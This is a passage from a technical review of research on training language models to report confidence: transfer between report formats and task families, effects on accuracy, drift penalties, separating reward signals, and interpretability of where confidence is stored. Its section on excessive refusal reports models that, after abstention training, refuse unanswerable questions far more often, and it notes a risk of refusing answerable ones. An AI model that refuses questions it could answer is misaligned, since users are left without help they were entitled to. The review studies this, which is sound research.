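| Llama 3.1 70B, MetaMedQA | 0.55 | 0.55 | **0.72** | **0.72** |
| Llama 3.1 70B, LegalBench | 0.58 | 0.60 | **0.67** | 0.63 |

The clearest exception to the lack of transfer is GPT on MetaMedQA, where training on ratings raised the share of good choices from 0.66 to 0.74, more than half of the gain from training on choices directly. But Steyvers and colleagues also measured how often the model picked the question with the higher agreement score, and this stayed at 0.67. Llama's choices on MetaMedQA didn't improve by either measure.

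Training on choices also improved GPT's ratings, raising their AUROC on new MMLU-Pro questions from 0.52 to 0.60, about half the gain from training on ratings. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that models learn the two tasks as distinct routines, but the exceptions suggest that the separation is incomplete, at least for GPT.

Training on both tasks helped the ratings most. On the three unseen datasets combined, AUROC was 0.76 for GPT and 0.74 for Llama, compared with 0.73 and 0.70 after training on ratings alone. For choices, training on both tasks helped GPT but not Llama. GPT picked the question with the higher agreement score 73% of the time, up from 67% after training on choices alone, while Llama dropped from 69% to 66%. The combined training sets were presumably about twice as large, so some of the benefit may come from the extra examples.

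### Why words transferred better than choices

No one has run both tests on the same trained model, so any explanation for the difference is an inference. The most likely explanation is that the word test changed only the vocabulary, while the choice test changed what the model had to judge.

The word test was much like training for a ConfTuner model, which answered one question and then wrote its confidence in that answer. In the choice test, the model had to compare two questions and write "Q1" or "Q2".

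The models often had the information they needed to choose well. After training on ratings, GPT rated right answers above wrong ones about 75% of the time on MetaMedQA (an AUROC of 0.75), so rating both questions and picking the higher one should produce a good choice about as often. When asked to choose directly, GPT chose well 74% of the time. On TruthfulQA, its ratings predict 73%, but it chose well only 44% of the time. Llama's ratings predict 64% to 71% on the three unseen datasets, and it reached 55% to 60%. (These predictions are approximate because the test pairs exclude questions with equal agreement scores.) A developer who has trained a model on ratings and needs a choice would probably do better to ask for two separate ratings and compare them.

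The timing of the report may matter as well, because Steyvers and colleagues' models gave ratings after answering but made choices before answering either question. Reports made before an answer usually discriminate less well, so the choice task might be hard for a model trained on ratings even if it understands what it has to judge. The choice prompt also contained no worked examples, while the ConfTuner prompt had three.

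A follow-up experiment could distinguish between these explanations by letting the rating-trained model answer both questions before it chooses. If its choices then improved to the level its ratings predict, timing would be the main problem. Otherwise, the change of judgment would be the better explanation.

### From retrieval to reasoning

A model can also fail because the questions are different, even when the report format stays the same. *Confidence is Not Universal* (ICML 2026) finds that confidence training doesn't transfer well between reasoning tasks and tasks in which the model retrieves or copies information.

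Training on reasoning tasks transferred to other reasoning tasks, often improving calibration without reducing accuracy. Training on retrieval tasks also transferred to other retrieval tasks, but it made both calibration and accuracy worse on reasoning tasks.

Using only supervised fine-tuning, the study restored transfer between the families by splitting confidence into two parts. Reasoning uncertainty is doubt about the steps that lead to an answer, and evidence localization uncertainty is doubt about whether the model has found the right information. For example, a model that adds up the expenses in a company report could use the wrong table or make a mistake in the sum, and a single "60%" doesn't distinguish between these errors.

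Untrained models show a similar divide. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reports that models' self-assessments predict performance better on factual retrieval than on reasoning. On reasoning-heavy tasks, a model's rating of the effort involved predicts performance better than its confidence does. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) suggests that a factual question's difficulty is apparent from surface features and similar for every model, whereas reasoning models judge a mathematics problem by working on it.

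Working on a problem doesn't always make a model's confidence reports more accurate. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 became more overconfident after solving logic problems. Its ECE rose from 0.341 to 0.472, and its AUROC fell from 0.767 to 0.695.

#### Evidence from other training runs

Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, found that confidence reports trained on one reasoning task transferred to others. They trained two small models on GSM8K to report confidence from 0 to 100 in steps of ten, using the share of correct answers among ten samples as the target. For Llama 3.2 3B, AUROC rose from 0.496 to 0.630 on MATH-500, which has harder mathematics problems, and from 0.539 to 0.726 on ARC-Challenge, which has science questions. ECE on MATH-500 fell from 0.473 to 0.178, but accuracy also rose by 15 percentage points, which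 could account for up to half of that improvement.

Qwen2.5 1.5B gained less. Its ECE on MATH-500 fell from 0.379 to 0.259, but its AUROC barely moved, from 0.599 to 0.603.

Some of Steyvers and colleagues' results also fit the division into families. When they trained on TriviaQA alone and tested ratings on GSM8K, ECE was 0.38 for GPT and 0.51 for Llama, compared with 0.04 for both models after training on GSM8K. GPT's accuracy on GSM8K also fell from 21% to 6%. Training on GSM8K lowered ECE on TriviaQA from 0.41 to 0.10 for GPT and from 0.27 to 0.19 for Llama, but neither model's ratings became much better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

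ConfTuner doesn't fit so neatly. Li and colleagues trained one version of Llama on HotpotQA and another on GSM8K. The table gives their AUROC scores, with the HotpotQA version's results in words in the last column:

| Test set | Untrained, numbers | Trained on HotpotQA, numbers | Trained on GSM8K, numbers | Trained on HotpotQA, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.688 | **0.738** | 0.655 | 0.720 |
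| GSM8K | 0.503 | 0.701 | **0.704** | 0.652 |
| TriviaQA | 0.602 | **0.682** | 0.598 | **0.682** |
| StrategyQA | 0.625 | 0.675 | **0.683** | 0.649 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.543 | 0.574 | **0.582** | 0.552 |

Training on the factual questions in HotpotQA transferred to mathematical reasoning, and worked as well on GSM8K as training on GSM8K itself. Training on mathematics, however, lowered AUROC on HotpotQA and made no real difference on TriviaQA.

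HotpotQA may be a poor example of a retrieval task, because its questions require the model to combine several facts and so involve reasoning as well as recall. GSM8K, by contrast, requires very little factual knowledge. The StrategyQA results do fit the division between retrieval and reasoning, since that dataset relies on implicit reasoning and the mathematics version did slightly better on it.

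Calibration transferred more widely than discrimination. Training on mathematics roughly halved expected calibration error on HotpotQA (from 0.480 to 0.231) and TriviaQA (from 0.190 to 0.100). A model can reduce this error by reporting lower confidence on every question, without getting better at recognizing which of its answers are wrong.

#### What carries over to distant subjects

Discrimination may also become less useful far from the training data, because the report starts to track something other than accuracy. Yax and colleagues tested this across their five datasets by comparing two correlations: that between confidence and accuracy, and that between confidence and how concentrated the model's probabilities were on one option.

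For heads trained on arithmetic, confidence on other arithmetic questions correlated more strongly with accuracy than with concentration, by an average of 0.23. On science and medical questions, the correlation with accuracy was 0.14 lower than the correlation with concentration. For heads trained on science or medicine, confidence correlated more strongly with concentration on every dataset. Across individual questions, too, confidence was closer to concentration the less a question resembled the training data.

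This kind of report can still flag questions that the model answers inconsistently, but it will miss errors that the model makes consistently. On medical topics absent from training, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence never fell below 25%, the accuracy of random guessing among four options. Its actual chance of picking the right option was often much lower because it kept choosing the same wrong one.

### Format and training data compared

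The ConfTuner results allow a rough comparison between changing the report format and changing the training data. Switching the version trained on HotpotQA from numbers to words lowered Llama's average AUROC over the five datasets by 0.023. Keeping the numbers but training on GSM8K instead lowered it by 0.030.

The averages are similar, but the losses occur on different datasets. On TriviaQA, switching to words caused no loss, while training on mathematics instead caused a loss of 0.084 and removed the benefit of training. On GSM8K, switching to words caused a loss of 0.048, and changing the training data caused none. Llama's reports in words were better after training than before on all five datasets, so for this model the worst subject mismatch did more harm than the worst format change. But the word prompt included definitions and examples, and each comparison involves only one or two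 training runs.

Wang and colleagues trained four report formats on mathematics. On general reasoning, their AUROC ranged from 0.677 for the labels "low", "medium" and "high" to 0.713 for probabilities in steps of 0.01. Within each format, AUROC was 0.12 to 0.15 lower on general reasoning than on mathematics. Some of that drop reflects harder test sets, because the untrained model's AUROC also fell by 0.06. Even so, changing the subject made a larger difference than changing among these four formats.

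The training procedure mattered at least as much as the format. Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning raised AUROC on general reasoning by 0.024 to 0.035, depending on the format, which is close to the gap between the best and worst formats. It also lowered ECE by 0.04 for the word format and by roughly 0.10 or more for every numeric format. The four finished versions differed from one another in ECE by less than 0.04.

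*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* also finds little difference in how well words and numbers transfer. The faithfulness score for numbers fell by 0.03 from PopQA, the training dataset, to Natural Questions and TriviaQA, and the scores for the two versions with words changed by no more than 0.02. The versions differ in training as well as format, but none of their scores fell much on new questions.

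All three datasets in that comparison consist of factual questions, so it remains unknown whether reports in words and numbers would transfer equally well from facts to mathematics.

### Rewording the request

Changing only the wording of the request should be the easiest test to pass, but researchers have neglected it more than any other test in trained models. Li and colleagues changed the timing as well as the instruction when they asked ConfTuner for its confidence before the answer. A model trained to abstain stopped saying "I don't know" on test prompts that dropped the instruction to say it instead of rewording it.

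Jang and colleagues found that wording can matter during training. They normally ask the model "How confident are you in your previous answer?" and train it to respond with a number. When they removed this question and had the model write the number as a second answer, training collapsed. They suggest that the model needs an explicit instruction to interpret the number. This result doesn't show whether a successfully trained model would still work with a different question about its confidence.

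In models that weren't trained to self-report, confidence reports seem fairly robust, on average, to changes in wording and scale. *I-CALM* (2026) gave GPT-4o mini several paraphrases of a prompt for PopQA questions, and the Brier scores of its reported confidence had overlapping confidence intervals. Changing the confidence scale also made little difference. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) finds that six to eight of the ten internal components most involved in a small model's inflated confidence stayed the same under three rewordings.

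Individual reports can change even when their average doesn't. If a new wording raises half of the reports by ten points and lowers the other half by ten, a program with a fixed confidence cut-off will accept different answers. Meyer and colleagues saw this on a small scale when rewording alone changed 4% to 9% of such decisions. *Asking Is Not Enough* (2026) therefore recommends that researchers record exactly how they obtained each confidence score, including the context in which the model gave it.

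A clean test of a trained model would keep its answers fixed and vary only the question about confidence. One version should ask for the chance that the answer is wrong. A model that writes "90%" for the chance of being right should write "10%" here, but it might write "90%" again if it has learned only to put a suitable number after its answer.

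## Checking what the training does to existing skills

A model that learns to report its confidence usually answers questions with the same weights, so the training can change its answers too. (A probe on a frozen model avoids this.) Calibration scores don't reveal the damage, since a model can lose knowledge and still describe its remaining ability accurately. Five checks cover most of what can go wrong:

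- accuracy before and after training, on the same questions and with the same prompt
- tasks that have nothing to do with the report, such as summarizing a document
- length and fluency, including repeated text and missing answers
- unwanted reports, such as a marker of doubt in an answer that needs none
- excessive refusal, meaning that the model declines questions it could have answered

Counting how many answers changed in each direction helps show whether a change in accuracy could be due to chance. Suppose accuracy on 1,000 questions falls by three points. If 60 right answers became wrong and 30 wrong ones became right, chance is an unlikely explanation. If 165 became wrong and 135 became right, the same net loss could plausibly be chance. Most of the comparisons below give only the totals.

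### Accuracy by training method

Li and colleagues measured accuracy for both ConfTuner and LACIE. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Model and test set | Original | ConfTuner | LACIE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, HotpotQA (as in training) | 36.2 | 33.2 | 18.5 |
| Llama, GSM8K | 79.7 | 78.5 | 68.5 |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 74.4 | 72.0 | 53.6 |
| Llama, StrategyQA | 71.1 | 66.8 | 65.6 |
| Llama, TruthfulQA | 37.3 | 37.0 | 33.5 |
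| Llama, average | 59.8 | 57.5 | 48.0 |
| Qwen, average | 56.7 | 56.1 | 56.2 |
| Ministral, average | 53.9 | 53.3 | 48.5 |

ConfTuner lowered Llama's accuracy on HotpotQA by three points, while LACIE cut it almost in half. Both versions wrote their confidence as a percentage, so the report format can't explain the difference. The difference probably arises because LACIE trains on preferences between whole responses, so it changes the answers directly, while ConfTuner's main loss applies only to the confidence number. The test format made little difference to ConfTuner's accuracy, which changed by at most 2.2 points on any dataset when the models reported their confidence in words.

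The losses also depend on the model and the subject. Qwen lost less than a point on average with either method. ConfTuner lowered all three models' accuracy on StrategyQA by three to six points, but raised Ministral's accuracy on TruthfulQA from 37.8% to 43.2%.

Guo and colleagues compared several ways of training Llama on 500 questions from 2WikiMultihopQA:

| Training | Form of the report | Exact match |
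|---|---|---|
| None | Decimal | 24.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Number | 21.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | One of four levels | 22.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | Integer | 24.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | Decimal | 27.4% |

The training method seems to matter more than the format here. The two supervised versions used the same data and differ by 1.3 points, or six or seven questions. Supervised fine-tuning on numbers and reinforcement learning with decimals differ by 6.3 points. Format may still have some effect. Decimals scored 2.8 points higher than integers with the same reward, but that difference could be chance, since each score comes from a single run on 500 questions.

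The supervised versions' decline isn't surprising, because they learned to reproduce about 9,500 of the original model's responses, including its mistakes, with only the confidence changed. That training doesn't encourage better answers, whereas the reinforcement learning reward is higher for correct ones. Cacioli's adapters also learned to reproduce answers along with percentages, and their accuracy fell by more than seven points.

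#### The right baseline for reinforcement learning

A gain over the original model doesn't prove that the confidence training was harmless, because reinforcement learning for correct answers alone might have gained more. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, made this comparison with Qwen3-8B on five sets of mathematics problems:

| Version | Source of the confidence | Accuracy |
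|---|---|---|
| Original | Token probabilities | 49.0% |
| Original | Written number | 46.4% |
| Trained for correct answers only | Token probabilities | 60.4% |
| Trained for correct answers only | Written number | 57.4% |
| RLCR | Written number | 56.5% |
| DCPO | Written number | 60.8% |

RLCR adds a Brier penalty to the reward for correct answers, as Guo and colleagues do. DCPO, Ma and colleagues' own method, trains the answer and the confidence separately.

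RLCR finished about ten points above the original model but 3.9 points below the best result from training for correct answers only. Ma and colleagues attribute the shortfall to a tradeoff between accuracy and calibration. But asking for a written number apparently lowers accuracy by about three points by itself, even in models that haven't been trained to give one. RLCR is only 0.9 points behind the correctness-only version that also had to write a number. That gap comes entirely from the two AIME contests, which have only 30 problems each, and RLCR was ahead on the other three sets.

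The evidence for a tradeoff is stronger in programming. On three coding benchmarks, RLCR averaged 48.2%, compared with 51.4% for training on correct answers alone and 51.5% for DCPO.

### What special tokens cost

The main drawback of Cohen and colleagues' IDK token is that it sometimes replaces a right answer. Mistral's recall stayed the same on TriviaQA but fell on all three parts of LAMA, a set of factual sentences to complete: from 48.1% to 40.6%, from 71.2% to 65.5%, and from 45.8% to 44.3%.

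Cohen and colleagues tested the model on an unrelated skill, summarization, and scored its summaries by ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference summary on a scale of 0 to 100. The scores fell only slightly, from 17.5 to 17.2 on legal texts, from 14.1 to 14.0 on online posts and from 37.2 to 36.9 on technical specifications.

However, Cohen and colleagues ignored the IDK token in this test because the model was likely to produce it somewhere in a long text. The scores show that the model can still summarize, but a user who left the token on might get a summary that it interrupts many times. The training loss treats every token the model fails to predict as a gap in its knowledge, even when the text merely uses a different wording, which would explain why the IDK token turns up in summaries. Cohen and colleagues suggest applying the loss mainly to factual tokens, such as names.

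They also sorted 200 wrong outputs from each of three trained models by comparing them with the original model's answers:

| Outcome | Mistral 7B | Pythia 2.8B | Pythia 70M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same wrong answer as before | 68.5% | 59.5% | 52% |
| Right before training, wrong after | 9% | 13.5% | 18.5% |
| A different wrong answer | 6.5% | 12.5% | 22% |
| Abstention in ordinary words | 16% | 14.5% | 7.5% |

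The real damage is in the answers that went from right to wrong, which were less common in larger models. On TriviaQA, the trained Mistral got about 20% of all questions wrong, so 9% of its errors would be roughly 2% of the questions. The abstentions in ordinary words are mostly a scoring problem. A response like "unknown" counts as an error even though a reader would take it to mean "I don't know", so the model's true precision is probably a little higher than reported.

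#### Finishing the answer

Training with Guo and colleagues' uncertainty marker raised average accuracy on six sets of factual questions from 17.7% to 28.5%, but the whole gain could come from the model learning to finish in the required format. The grader reads the answer from a final line that begins with "Answer:", and only 58.9% of the original model's responses had such a line, compared with 99.9% after training. When its responses did have one, the original model was right about 30% of the time.

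The results by dataset are more mixed. The third column divides the original model's accuracy by the share of its responses that had an answer line:

| Dataset | Original, all responses | Original, responses with an answer line | Trained, all responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 12.4% | 24% | 25.6% |
| HotpotQA | 22.0% | 35% | 27.8% |
| MuSiQue | 4.2% | 8% | 6.6% |
| Natural Questions | 21.6% | 28% | 40.8% |
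| TriviaQA | 36.2% | 50% | 56.0% |

The model may have finished more often on easy questions, so the third column probably overstates what it would score if it always finished. Even so, the format can't plausibly explain the result on Natural Questions, because that would require 83% of the unfinished responses to contain a right answer, compared with 28% of the finished ones. The training probably improved the answers there, and perhaps on TriviaQA too.

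Encouraging the model to use the marker more often may have reduced its accuracy. On a separate set of 1,100 questions, the model reached 48.7% with an earlier reward and 46.6% with the final one, which produced more markers. Both are well above the original 29.7%.

The extra markers can also cause unnecessary searches if a program retrieves documents whenever a marker appears. In one published response, the model correctly gives 1966 as the year England last won the World Cup, but then adds the marker and a comment that it isn't clear when they last won, since they haven't won since 1966.

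### Excessive refusal

Models that learn to refuse in ordinary words can also become too cautious. This happened to some of the models trained by Jain and colleagues and by Feng and colleagues.

Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026), in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, looked for this problem in three models that can read images. They trained each model with four methods and asked 900 questions that the accompanying image couldn't answer. DPO, ORPO and SimPO are methods that learn from preferences between responses. These are the refusal rates when the prompt didn't mention refusing:

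| Training | InternVL3 2B | InternVL3 8B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 26.6% | 34.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 87.7% | 90.3% | 94.9% |
| ORPO | 83.9% | 87.3% | 94.2% |
| DPO | 40.4% | 31.1% | 88.7% |
| SimPO | 20.0% | 27.7% | 38.9% |

Despite these large increases, no trained version refused any of 176 requests to explain what was in an image. The change in accuracy on MMMU, a set of exam questions with images, ranged from −2.15 to +0.92 points, and every confidence interval included zero.

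This is encouraging, but the tests were fairly easy to pass. A request to describe a picture looks nothing like a question that the picture can't answer. A model is more likely to refuse too often on questions that resemble the unanswerable ones, such as a question about a small but visible detail. All 900 test questions were unanswerable, so they couldn't test for this. The MMMU test had only 650 questions, too few to rule out a loss of a point or two.

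Some versions of the model also refused and attempted an answer in the same response, up to a third of the time. A person might find that helpful, but a program has to classify such a response as an answer or a refusal.

Prompting can also increase refusals. When Suresh and colleagues told the untrained models to refuse if the image lacked enough evidence, the refusal rates rose to between 41% and 65%. If such an instruction causes trouble, a developer can remove it more easily than a trained habit.

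### Self-checking as a side effect

Confidence training can also change how a model reasons, even if the training examples contain no lessons in reasoning. When Jang and colleagues trained their two small models, they computed the loss only on the confidence score and the tags around it. The reasoning still became longer in every test:

| Model and test set | Accuracy | Average length in tokens |
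|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, GSM8K (as in training) | 68.7% → 71.3% | 227 → 289 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MATH-500 | 41.2% → 56.6% | 417 → 559 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, ARC-Challenge | 65.4% → 69.5% | 211 → 293 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, GSM8K (as in training) | 67.9% → 69.6% | 250 → 292 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, MATH-500 | 55.0% → 56.4% | 445 → 478 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, ARC-Challenge | 52.1% → 56.8% | 106 → 115 |

Llama also began to check its own work, with phrases such as "let me double-check". GPT-4.1 classified about 20% of Llama's GSM8K responses as containing self-checking, up from less than 1.5% before training. Self-checking was most common when Llama later reported low confidence. Responses with a reported confidence of 0 were nearly five times as long as the original model's average response.

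The confidence score comes after the reasoning, so it can't prompt the model to check its work. The training must instead affect the reasoning through the weights. Learning to predict whether an answer is right changes the same weights that produce the reasoning, and perhaps makes the model more sensitive to signs of error while it is still working.

A control experiment supports the idea that the content of the labels matters. When Jang and colleagues assigned the confidence labels at random, responses were about 49 tokens shorter than with the real labels and accuracy was 2.1 points lower. Random labels therefore produced only about a fifth of the gains in length and accuracy. Some of the accuracy gain could still come from following the format more reliably, as with the uncertainty marker, because the grader takes the answer from between two tags.

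Jang and colleagues describe the trained model as more concise when it is confident. But Llama's responses were 27% to 39% longer on average, and a developer would pay for the extra tokens.

A developer can also explicitly ask a model to revise its answers. Li and colleagues told Qwen to revise any answer with a confidence below 50%. This raised the ConfTuner-trained model's accuracy by 1.0 point on HotpotQA and 1.6 points on TruthfulQA. The untrained model lost 0.3 and 0.5 points, probably because its confidence didn't reliably indicate which answers needed revising.

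### Protecting the original skills

#### Drift penalties

The simplest remedy is to penalize the model for moving away from its original predictions. At each token of the answer, the training program compares the new probabilities p with the original ones q:

KL divergence = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

total loss = loss on the report + λ × sum of the KL divergences

The divergence is zero if nothing has changed, and λ sets how strictly the penalty applies. Suppose the original model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.73 and "Canberra" 0.27 as the capital of Australia. If training moves both to 0.5, the divergence is about 0.12. The penalty applies even though the model has moved toward the right answer, so it can limit improvements as well as damage.

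Kapoor and colleagues found that a drift penalty greatly improved calibration. Averaged over six models, the penalty reduced ECE from 29.9% to 10.8%, but raised AUROC only from 70.2% to 71.6%. These figures measure the quality of the confidence estimates, not how well the penalty protects the model's answers.

Jang and colleagues measured accuracy and found that whether the penalty helps depends on when the model reports its confidence. When the model reported it before reasoning, accuracy fell below the untrained model's, and it fell sharply without the penalty. When the model reported it afterwards, it did at least as well without the penalty as with it. A penalty on the reasoning would presumably have discouraged useful self-checking too.

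Li and colleagues add a language-modeling loss for a similar purpose when training Llama. Llama still lost more accuracy than Qwen and Ministral, which they trained without this loss.

#### Separate signals for the answer and the confidence

DCPO addresses a problem with combined rewards. Suppose a model gives two wrong answers to the same question, one with 10% confidence and one with 90%. Under the Brier-type reward, they earn −0.01 and −0.81. Reinforcement learning applies a response's reward to all of its tokens, so it favors the reasoning in the 10% response over that in the 90% response, although both led to a wrong answer.

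Ma and colleagues therefore split each response in two. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a delimiter token, then its confidence. The tokens before the delimiter earn 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The confidence tokens earn

−|confidence − target|

where the target is a mix of graded correctness and the group average. Each reward updates only the probabilities of its own tokens.

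Training without this separation lowered average accuracy on mathematics from 60.8% to 57.3% and raised ECE from 0.128 to 0.258. Using stored responses instead of fresh ones lowered accuracy even more, to 56.3%. This may also help explain why supervised fine-tuning on stored responses did badly in Guo and colleagues' comparison.

Training can make an overconfident model both more accurate and less overconfident, although a particular reward can still make these goals conflict. Ma and colleagues also offer a proof that improving accuracy conflicts with improving calibration in such a model. If its right answers tend to come with higher confidence, making them more common also raises average confidence, which is already too high. But they hold accuracy fixed when they derive how to improve calibration. Suppose average confidence is 90% on right answers and 80% on wrong ones, and training turns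 10% of all answers from wrong to right. Average confidence rises by one point and accuracy by ten, so the model becomes less overconfident.

Even with DCPO, the same weights produce both parts of the response, so training one part can change the other. In the experiment by Jang and colleagues, training on the confidence tokens alone changed the reasoning. The change was helpful, but the method doesn't guarantee that it will be.

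#### Adapters that switch off

LoRA allows a stricter separation because a program can leave out the adapters' correction, BAx, while the model answers and restore it for the report. The answers then come from the original weights, so the training can't make them worse. Kapoor and colleagues' approach would suit this because the model answers first and estimates its correctness in a separate step.

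As with Yax and colleagues' adapted copy, the system normally has to process the text again before producing the report. This takes less time than writing the same amount of text because the model can process existing tokens in parallel.

This remedy works when the report is a number, a word or a yes-or-no probability that comes after the answer. It doesn't work for an abstain token that replaces the answer or a marker that appears during reasoning, because the model needs the trained weights while it is answering.

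Switching the adapters off also removes any benefits of the training, such as self-checking. A developer who wants both better answers and self-reports could first train the model for accuracy, then freeze it and add adapters that are active only for the report.

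## Why formats generalize differently

When Li and colleagues trained models to report confidence in numbers, the models' reports in words improved too. But when Steyvers and colleagues trained models to rate their answers, the models mostly got no better at choosing between two questions. At least three explanations could account for why some training carries over and some doesn't:

- **A shared signal.** The model has a single internal estimate of how good its answer is, and every report format draws on it. Training only improves how the model expresses this estimate. Better reports in one format should then mean better reports in the others, and changing the estimate inside the model should shift them all.
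- **Separate routes.** The model produces each kind of report in its own way, and training improves only the kind it practices. Little should carry over, and a change inside the model could shift its numbers without shifting its words.
- **Pretrained meaning.** Training carries over between formats whose tokens already have the right meaning. A model has seen many texts in which "90%" and "almost certain" mean similar things, so learning to use one should help it use the other. A newly added token has no such history, so learning to use it shouldn't help with either.

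More than one of these explanations could be true. Most of the evidence comes from models not trained to report confidence, so it shows more about what models are like before this training than about what the training changes.

### A shared signal

#### Where Gemma stores its confidence

A model might assess its answer only when asked for its confidence, or it might do so automatically while answering and retrieve the result later. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* tests both possibilities, mainly in Gemma 3 27B on TriviaQA questions. The prompt contains a question, the model's answer and a line break, followed by a request for a verbal confidence category and a final colon, after which the model writes the category.

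The order matters because a language model processes text from left to right. Its hidden state at the line break can depend on the question and the answer but not on the request that follows, so any confidence signal there must come from an assessment the model makes automatically.

The main method is activation patching, which takes three steps:

1. The researchers run the model normally and save its hidden states.
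2. They run it again but replace the answer's token embeddings with averages from 100 other examples. The model can no longer tell which answer it is rating, and its confidence drops to the lowest category.
3. They repeat the second run while restoring one saved hidden state, at one position and in one layer. If the original confidence returns, that state contained enough information to produce it.

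Restoring the state at the line break brought back part of the confidence, with the largest effect around layer 25. Restoring the state at the colon brought back nearly all of it, but only after layer 30. This is expected because the model writes its report from the colon. Restoring the state at the token just after the line break had no effect.

Ablation tests whether a model's output depends on a particular state. The researchers left the answer intact and replaced the state at the line break with its average over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence examples. This only partly disrupted the reports, so the model probably holds some of the same information elsewhere. When the researchers instead copied the state at the line break from a low-confidence example into a high-confidence one, confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same.

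A further experiment traced how information moves between positions by blocking attention, the mechanism through which one token's hidden state takes in information from earlier tokens. With a short prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9, blocking the line break's access to the answer changed about 20% of the reports. Blocking the colon's access to the line break changed about 21%, and this effect peaked several layers later. Blocking the colon's direct access to the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than a control did. The information therefore seems to pass from the answer to the line break and then to the colon.

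The line break played the same role when the prompt asked for a number from 0 to 100, and also in Qwen 2.5 7B. This is good evidence that the number and word formats share a store of information. If two prompts are identical up to the line break, the hidden state there is identical, whether the user then asks for a number or a word. The two formats could still use different parts of that state, which these experiments don't test.

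#### Shifting several formats at once

Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, tested more directly whether formats share a mechanism. They gave Qwen3-4B short stories, such as one about a pencil hidden in one of three boxes. Some stories ruled out two boxes, so the pencil's location was certain, while others ruled out only one. The model expressed its certainty by writing "is" or "might", by answering or saying "I don't know", or by giving a score from 1 to 5.

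They then broke the model's computation into features with a transcoder, a network that imitates a layer using many small components, few of which are active at once. From the stories with "is" and "might", they picked the 20 features that contributed most to expressing uncertainty. Suppressing these features in cases where the model had correctly expressed uncertainty cut its success from 99% to 0%. Tripling their activity in cases where the model had been wrongly certain had very different effects on the three formats:

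| Format | Uncertain stories with a wrongly certain response | Errors fixed by boosting the features |
|---|---|---|
| "Is" or "might" | 14% | 32 of 34 |
| Answer or "I don't know" | 27% | 30 of 82 |
| Score from 1 to 5 | 80% | 1 of 241 |

Features found through the word "might" also led the model to say "I don't know", so these two formats share part of a mechanism. The result for numbers is ambiguous. On these errors, the model gave "5" an average probability of 0.95, so the features may have pushed in the right direction but too weakly to change the score. The timing also differed, because the number prompt had the model state its confidence without answering first. And the task was to judge whether a story settles a question, which isn't quite the same as judging whether one's own answer is right.

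#### Commitment and correctness

Even if every format draws on the same signal, that signal may not be about correctness. In Kumaran's experiments, a model's stated confidence was a better predictor of whether it would later choose to give its answer to a user than of whether the answer was right. The difference in AUROC averaged 0.16 over 46 combinations of model, dataset, prompt and report format. Whether the report was a number or a verbal category made no significant difference, which is consistent with a shared signal. Confidence based on token probabilities predicted both outcomes about equally well.

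Verbal confidence should predict a model's choice somewhat better than its correctness, because the model makes the choice itself, while correctness depends on facts it may not know. Kumaran therefore removed the part of verbal confidence that token probabilities could account for. In models that answered without reasoning first, the remainder still predicted the choice, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but not correctness (0.49).

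The same imbalance appears in the model's hidden states. In Gemma 4 31B, a linear probe on the hidden state just after the answer, before any mention of the later choice, predicted that choice with an AUROC of 0.94. A probe for correctness reached only 0.66.

This is a problem for the idea that training only improves expression. A signal about commitment to an answer could transfer perfectly from numbers to words and still predict correctness poorly in both. Training on graded answers would have to draw more heavily on whatever information the model has about correctness.

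#### A test with switchable adapters

Researchers could use LoRA adapters to find out which part of the process training improves. They could take a model trained to write numbers and switch its adapters on only up to the line break after the answer, then only from the request onward, and test both arrangements with numbers and with words.

If the first arrangement improves both formats, training has changed the stored estimate itself. If the second improves both, training has improved the expression of a shared signal. If the second improves numbers but not words, training has improved a separate route for producing numbers. No one seems to have run this experiment, although it needs little more than a trained model and a program that can switch the adapters partway through the text.

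### Separate routes

Ghosh and colleagues found only weak correlations between numbers, verbal labels and decisions to answer in untrained models. These correlations are weaker evidence for separate routes than they seem, because 13,121 of the 15,000 numeric reports were 90 or higher. When nearly all the numbers are alike, they can't correlate strongly with anything, even if they come from the same signal as the other reports. The narrow range of numbers doesn't explain the weak correlation between labels and decisions.

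Some training results also fit this explanation. LACIE raised Llama's and Qwen's AUROC when they reported in numbers but lowered it when they reported in words, even though both formats already had a clear meaning from pretraining. Neither a shared signal nor pretrained meaning explains this difference, unless something else about the new prompt disrupted the models.

#### One position, two kinds of confidence

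In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) examined Gemma 3 27B's hidden state at the colon just before the model answers a multiple-choice question. A linear decoder applied to that state explained 39% of the variation in the model's verbal confidence, which they collected in a separate step, and 58% of the variation in its confidence based on token probabilities.

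Most of this information was not common to both. The hidden state explained 27% of the variation in verbal confidence beyond what token-based confidence explained, and 45% of the variation in token-based confidence beyond what verbal confidence explained. Subtracting these from the totals leaves only 12 or 13 percentage points that either measure could have predicted from the other. So one position holds information for both kinds of confidence, but the two readouts are partly independent. This falls between a shared signal and separate routes, with different reports drawing on a single state but weighting its several dimensions differently.

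A model doesn't necessarily use the information that a decoder can find in it. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, steering, patching and ablating the state just before the answer had no effect on the confidence that Gemma later stated. But Kumaran and colleagues found that the state at this kind of position strongly affects abstention. They made Gemma more or less confident by adding a vector to its hidden states, and its abstention rate ranged from 66.5% at the low-confidence extreme to 7.0% at the high-confidence one.

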